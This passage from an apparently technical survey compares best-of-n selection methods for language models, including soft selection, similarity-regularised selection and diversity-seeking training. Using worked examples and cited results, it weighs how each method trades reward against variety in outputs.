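| Reply | Score | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line "no" | −0.4 | 6% | 0.01% |
| Anecdote | 0.3 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Paragraph | 1.1 | 26% | 4% |
| Bulleted list | 1.9 | 57% | 96% |

At λ = 1, the rule selects the list 69% of the time and the paragraph 31% of the time, the same split that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts among raters. At λ = 0.25, the rule is nearly as strict as ordinary best-of-n.

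Under soft selection with λ fixed, the winners' distribution approaches the RLHF target with penalty strength λ as n grows. Diversity then settles at a level set by λ, even if the system draws more candidates.

How soon the output distribution settles as n grows also depends on λ. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* proves that the KL divergence from the target to the actual distribution is at most sinh(1/(2λ))²/n. At λ = 0.5 and n = 16, this bound is below 0.1 nats. At λ = 0.1, keeping the bound below 0.1 nats takes more than 55,000 candidates, so with a small λ the distribution of winners may keep changing as n rises into the thousands.

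The paper's example has three possible answers, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The paper reports scores and KL, but we can also calculate diversity from these numbers. Two answers from the base model match 61% of the time. With a very large budget, two ordinary best-of-n runs almost always match, while two soft selection runs at λ = 0.25 match 40% of the time. Soft selection has a lower average score, 0.46 instead of 0.82. But best-of-12 also averages 0.46, and its runs match 47% of the time, so soft selection gives slightly more variety for the same score in this example.

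For templates, soft selection can lose its diversity advantage over ordinary best-of-n when the two are compared at equal average scores. As with local search for images, much of the variety it preserves comes from optimising less. In the earlier constructed model, soft selection with λ = 1 and a large budget raises the template's share from 10% to only 15%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Ordinary best-of-1,000 raises it to 34% with normal scores. But with those scores, soft selection at λ = 1 improves the average score by only about one standard deviation. Ordinary best-of-4 achieves the same improvement and also gives the template a share of about 15%. Only 6% of best-of-4 winners score below the base model's average, compared with 16% under soft selection.

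Soft selection has a clearer advantage when one setting must handle many kinds of prompt. When all the scores for a prompt are close, soft selection chooses almost at random. Ordinary best-of-n favours templates most strongly in these cases.

Experiments on soft selection have mainly tested whether it limits overoptimisation. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, used prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and sampled up to 256 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model. With a weak reward model, the answers chosen by ordinary best-of-n became less harmless at large n, as judged by a separate language model, and soft selection reduced this decline. Their theory favours ordinary best-of-n when the reward model makes no errors.

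They converted each score to its quantile among 256 answers and weighted the answers by exp(β × quantile), where β plays the role of 1/λ. With a large pool and β = 8, a fresh answer from the base model would outscore the selected answer about one time in eight, the same rate as for ordinary best-of-7. Here too, softening the selection resembles reducing the sample budget.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar benefit in a mathematical example with budgets from 1 to 80. Soft selection weakens the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the highest-scoring candidate to have too high a score.

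The protection can be modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied soft selection to robot-control models, choosing among 75 candidate actions. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft settings raised this by eight or nine percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain, and no setting was best on every measure. These three studies report rewards, safety or KL, but not how varied the chosen outputs were.

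### Favouring answers close to the other candidates

Regularised best-of-n keeps the choice strict but adds a second term to the score. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, choose the candidate with the highest value of

score + w × average similarity to the candidates in the pool,

where w sets the strength of the second term and similarity is the cosine between embeddings. With w = 0 this is ordinary best-of-n. With a very large w, the scores no longer matter, and the method returns the most central candidate.

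Suppose the list in the kitchen example has an average similarity of 0.4 and the paragraph 0.7. The list still scores higher at w = 2, by 2.7 to 2.5, but the paragraph scores higher at w = 4, by 3.9 to 3.5.

The rationale for penalizing unusual answers is that a reward model is most likely to be wrong about them, so their high scores deserve less trust. Jinnai and colleagues found that using a KL penalty for this rarely helped. The penalty depends on exact wording, so it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated answers, even though their embeddings are almost the same.

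They tested the method with up to 128 candidates per prompt and three fairly weak reward models, whose rankings had correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of a stronger one. The stronger model scored the regularised version above ordinary best-of-n in most settings. They had also used the stronger model to choose w on separate prompts, so a developer without a trusted judge might choose a worse value. They report the regularised version's scores but not how similar its selected answers were to one another.

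This protection probably makes repeated answers more alike. Large pools drawn for the same prompt have nearly the same centre, so the second term favours answers near the same point in every run. A constructed example shows the size of the effect. The base model's answers lie on a line from casual to formal, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores have the same spread and are unrelated to formality, and each is reduced by half the average squared distance to the other candidates.

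| Sample budget n | Spread of winners, ordinary best-of-n | Spread of winners, regularised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 60,000 | 1.0 | 0.43 |

Ordinary selection does not change the range of formality, but regularised selection narrows it. This narrowing increases with the budget, because a large pool contains high-scoring candidates that are also close to the centre.

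The effect on templates depends on how common they are in the base model's answers. If one answer in ten is a list, lists will tend to lie far from the centre and the second term will limit their spread, whereas if seven in ten are lists, the term will favour them. The method therefore guards against a reward model that overrates unusual answers, but offers little protection against one that overrates what the base model already does most often. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes a related, pessimistic approach to unfamiliar answers, which could cause the same narrowing.

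This narrowing is desirable for questions with one correct answer. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) selects the candidate nearest the centre of the pool, without using a reward model. With 40 candidates from a small model, this method solved 90.0% of school mathematics problems, about the same as majority voting (90.2%).

For open-ended requests, a narrower correction may reduce variety less. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, show that regularisation amounts to choosing the answer with the best worst-case score if the reward model's error is within certain limits. A simple version they based on sentence length outperformed the earlier methods, which fits the *BiasReducer* result that length accounts for some of what selection exploits. A length term does not pull answers towards a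 common idea or stance, so it should preserve more variety than a similarity term, though they compared the methods on reward, not diversity.

### Choosing for difference among good answers

All these methods can return the same good answer on every run because none of them rewards diversity. Some training methods set a minimum quality and then add a reward for diversity.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample a pool of answers and keep those whose scores are within ρ per cent of the top, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. They use the most unusual of these as the preferred example and the most ordinary answer near the bottom of the range as the rejected one. They then train the model on these pairs with DPO, which normally contrasts the best answer with the worst.

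In the kitchen example, the scores span 2.3 points. At ρ = 40, the cutoff is 0.98, so the list and the paragraph both qualify, and the method ranks the more unusual one higher. At ρ = 30, only the list qualifies.

Lanchantin and colleagues measured both diversity and reward. In one test, a trained model suggested keywords for a story title, and the original Llama model wrote 16 one-paragraph stories from those keywords.

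| Source of the keywords | Different words in the stories | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| Diverse version, ρ = 10 | 737 | 0.1625 |
| Diverse version, ρ = 20 | 784 | 0.1603 |
| Diverse version, ρ = 50 | 921 | 0.1528 |

Ordinary training made the stories less varied but raised their scores from the reward model ArmoRM. At ρ = 10, the diverse version recovered half of the lost variety and kept more than half of the gain in reward. Higher values of ρ increased variety further but reduced the reward. ArmoRM had also selected the training examples, so these scores are not an independent test of quality.

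*Forty Shades of Blue* generates six answers at a time, each under a different role number. It sets the quality threshold for each prompt using the scores of five answers from the model before training. An answer that passes earns a bonus based on its distance from the most similar of the other five in its group. Two near-copies therefore earn almost no bonus, even if a very different third answer raises the group's average distance.

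After this training, the model gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, up from 18. Compared with the best version of Lanchantin and colleagues' method, its embedding diversity was higher (0.482 against 0.274), and its average accuracy on seven general tests was 7 percentage points higher. Without the role number, the model goes back to giving a single standard answer, which suits factual questions.

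If a threshold were applied at selection time, a larger budget would provide more good answers to choose from. With normally distributed scores and ρ = 10, about two candidates pass at n = 16 and about seven at n = 1,000.

But always choosing the most unusual passing answer could still make runs return similar answers. Suppose three story ideas pass the threshold and make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the passing answers. With a large enough pool, the rule returns the rarest idea every time. In training with fresh samples, an idea that the model learns to prefer stops being rare, but with a fixed base model it stays rare and the rule keeps choosing it. A service that returns one answer would do better to choose at random among those that pass, or to compare them with answers it has already given.

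Rules that choose several answers at once avoid losing diversity within each set, and some already work at selection time. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) picks a group of images from a large pool based on the sum of their quality scores and the distances between them. To save computation, it discards weak candidates before they are fully generated. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) sets a cutoff a fixed distance below the best score and pushes images that pass it away from one another. It adjusts the images during generation, so it goes beyond selection.

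For text, *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) first uses the model's internal representations to reduce a large pool to a small, varied subset, and then passes only that subset to a checker. This raises the chance that the subset contains at least one correct answer, without the checker having to score the whole pool.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) combines quality and difference in a single formula, called a determinantal point process. For two answers, the probability of choosing the pair is proportional to

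quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity²).

If two answers each have quality 1 and their similarity is 0.9, the pair scores 0.19. If each has quality 0.6 and their similarity is 0.3, the pair scores 0.33, so the formula favours the weaker but more varied pair. A temperature setting controls how much quality counts. Quality here comes from the language model's own probabilities, not from a reward model, so giving quality more weight favours text that the model already gives a high probability.

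These set-based rules select for variety only among answers to the same prompt. A system could return a list, an essay and an anecdote for every request, which would give each user a real choice but repeat the same three templates across all prompts.
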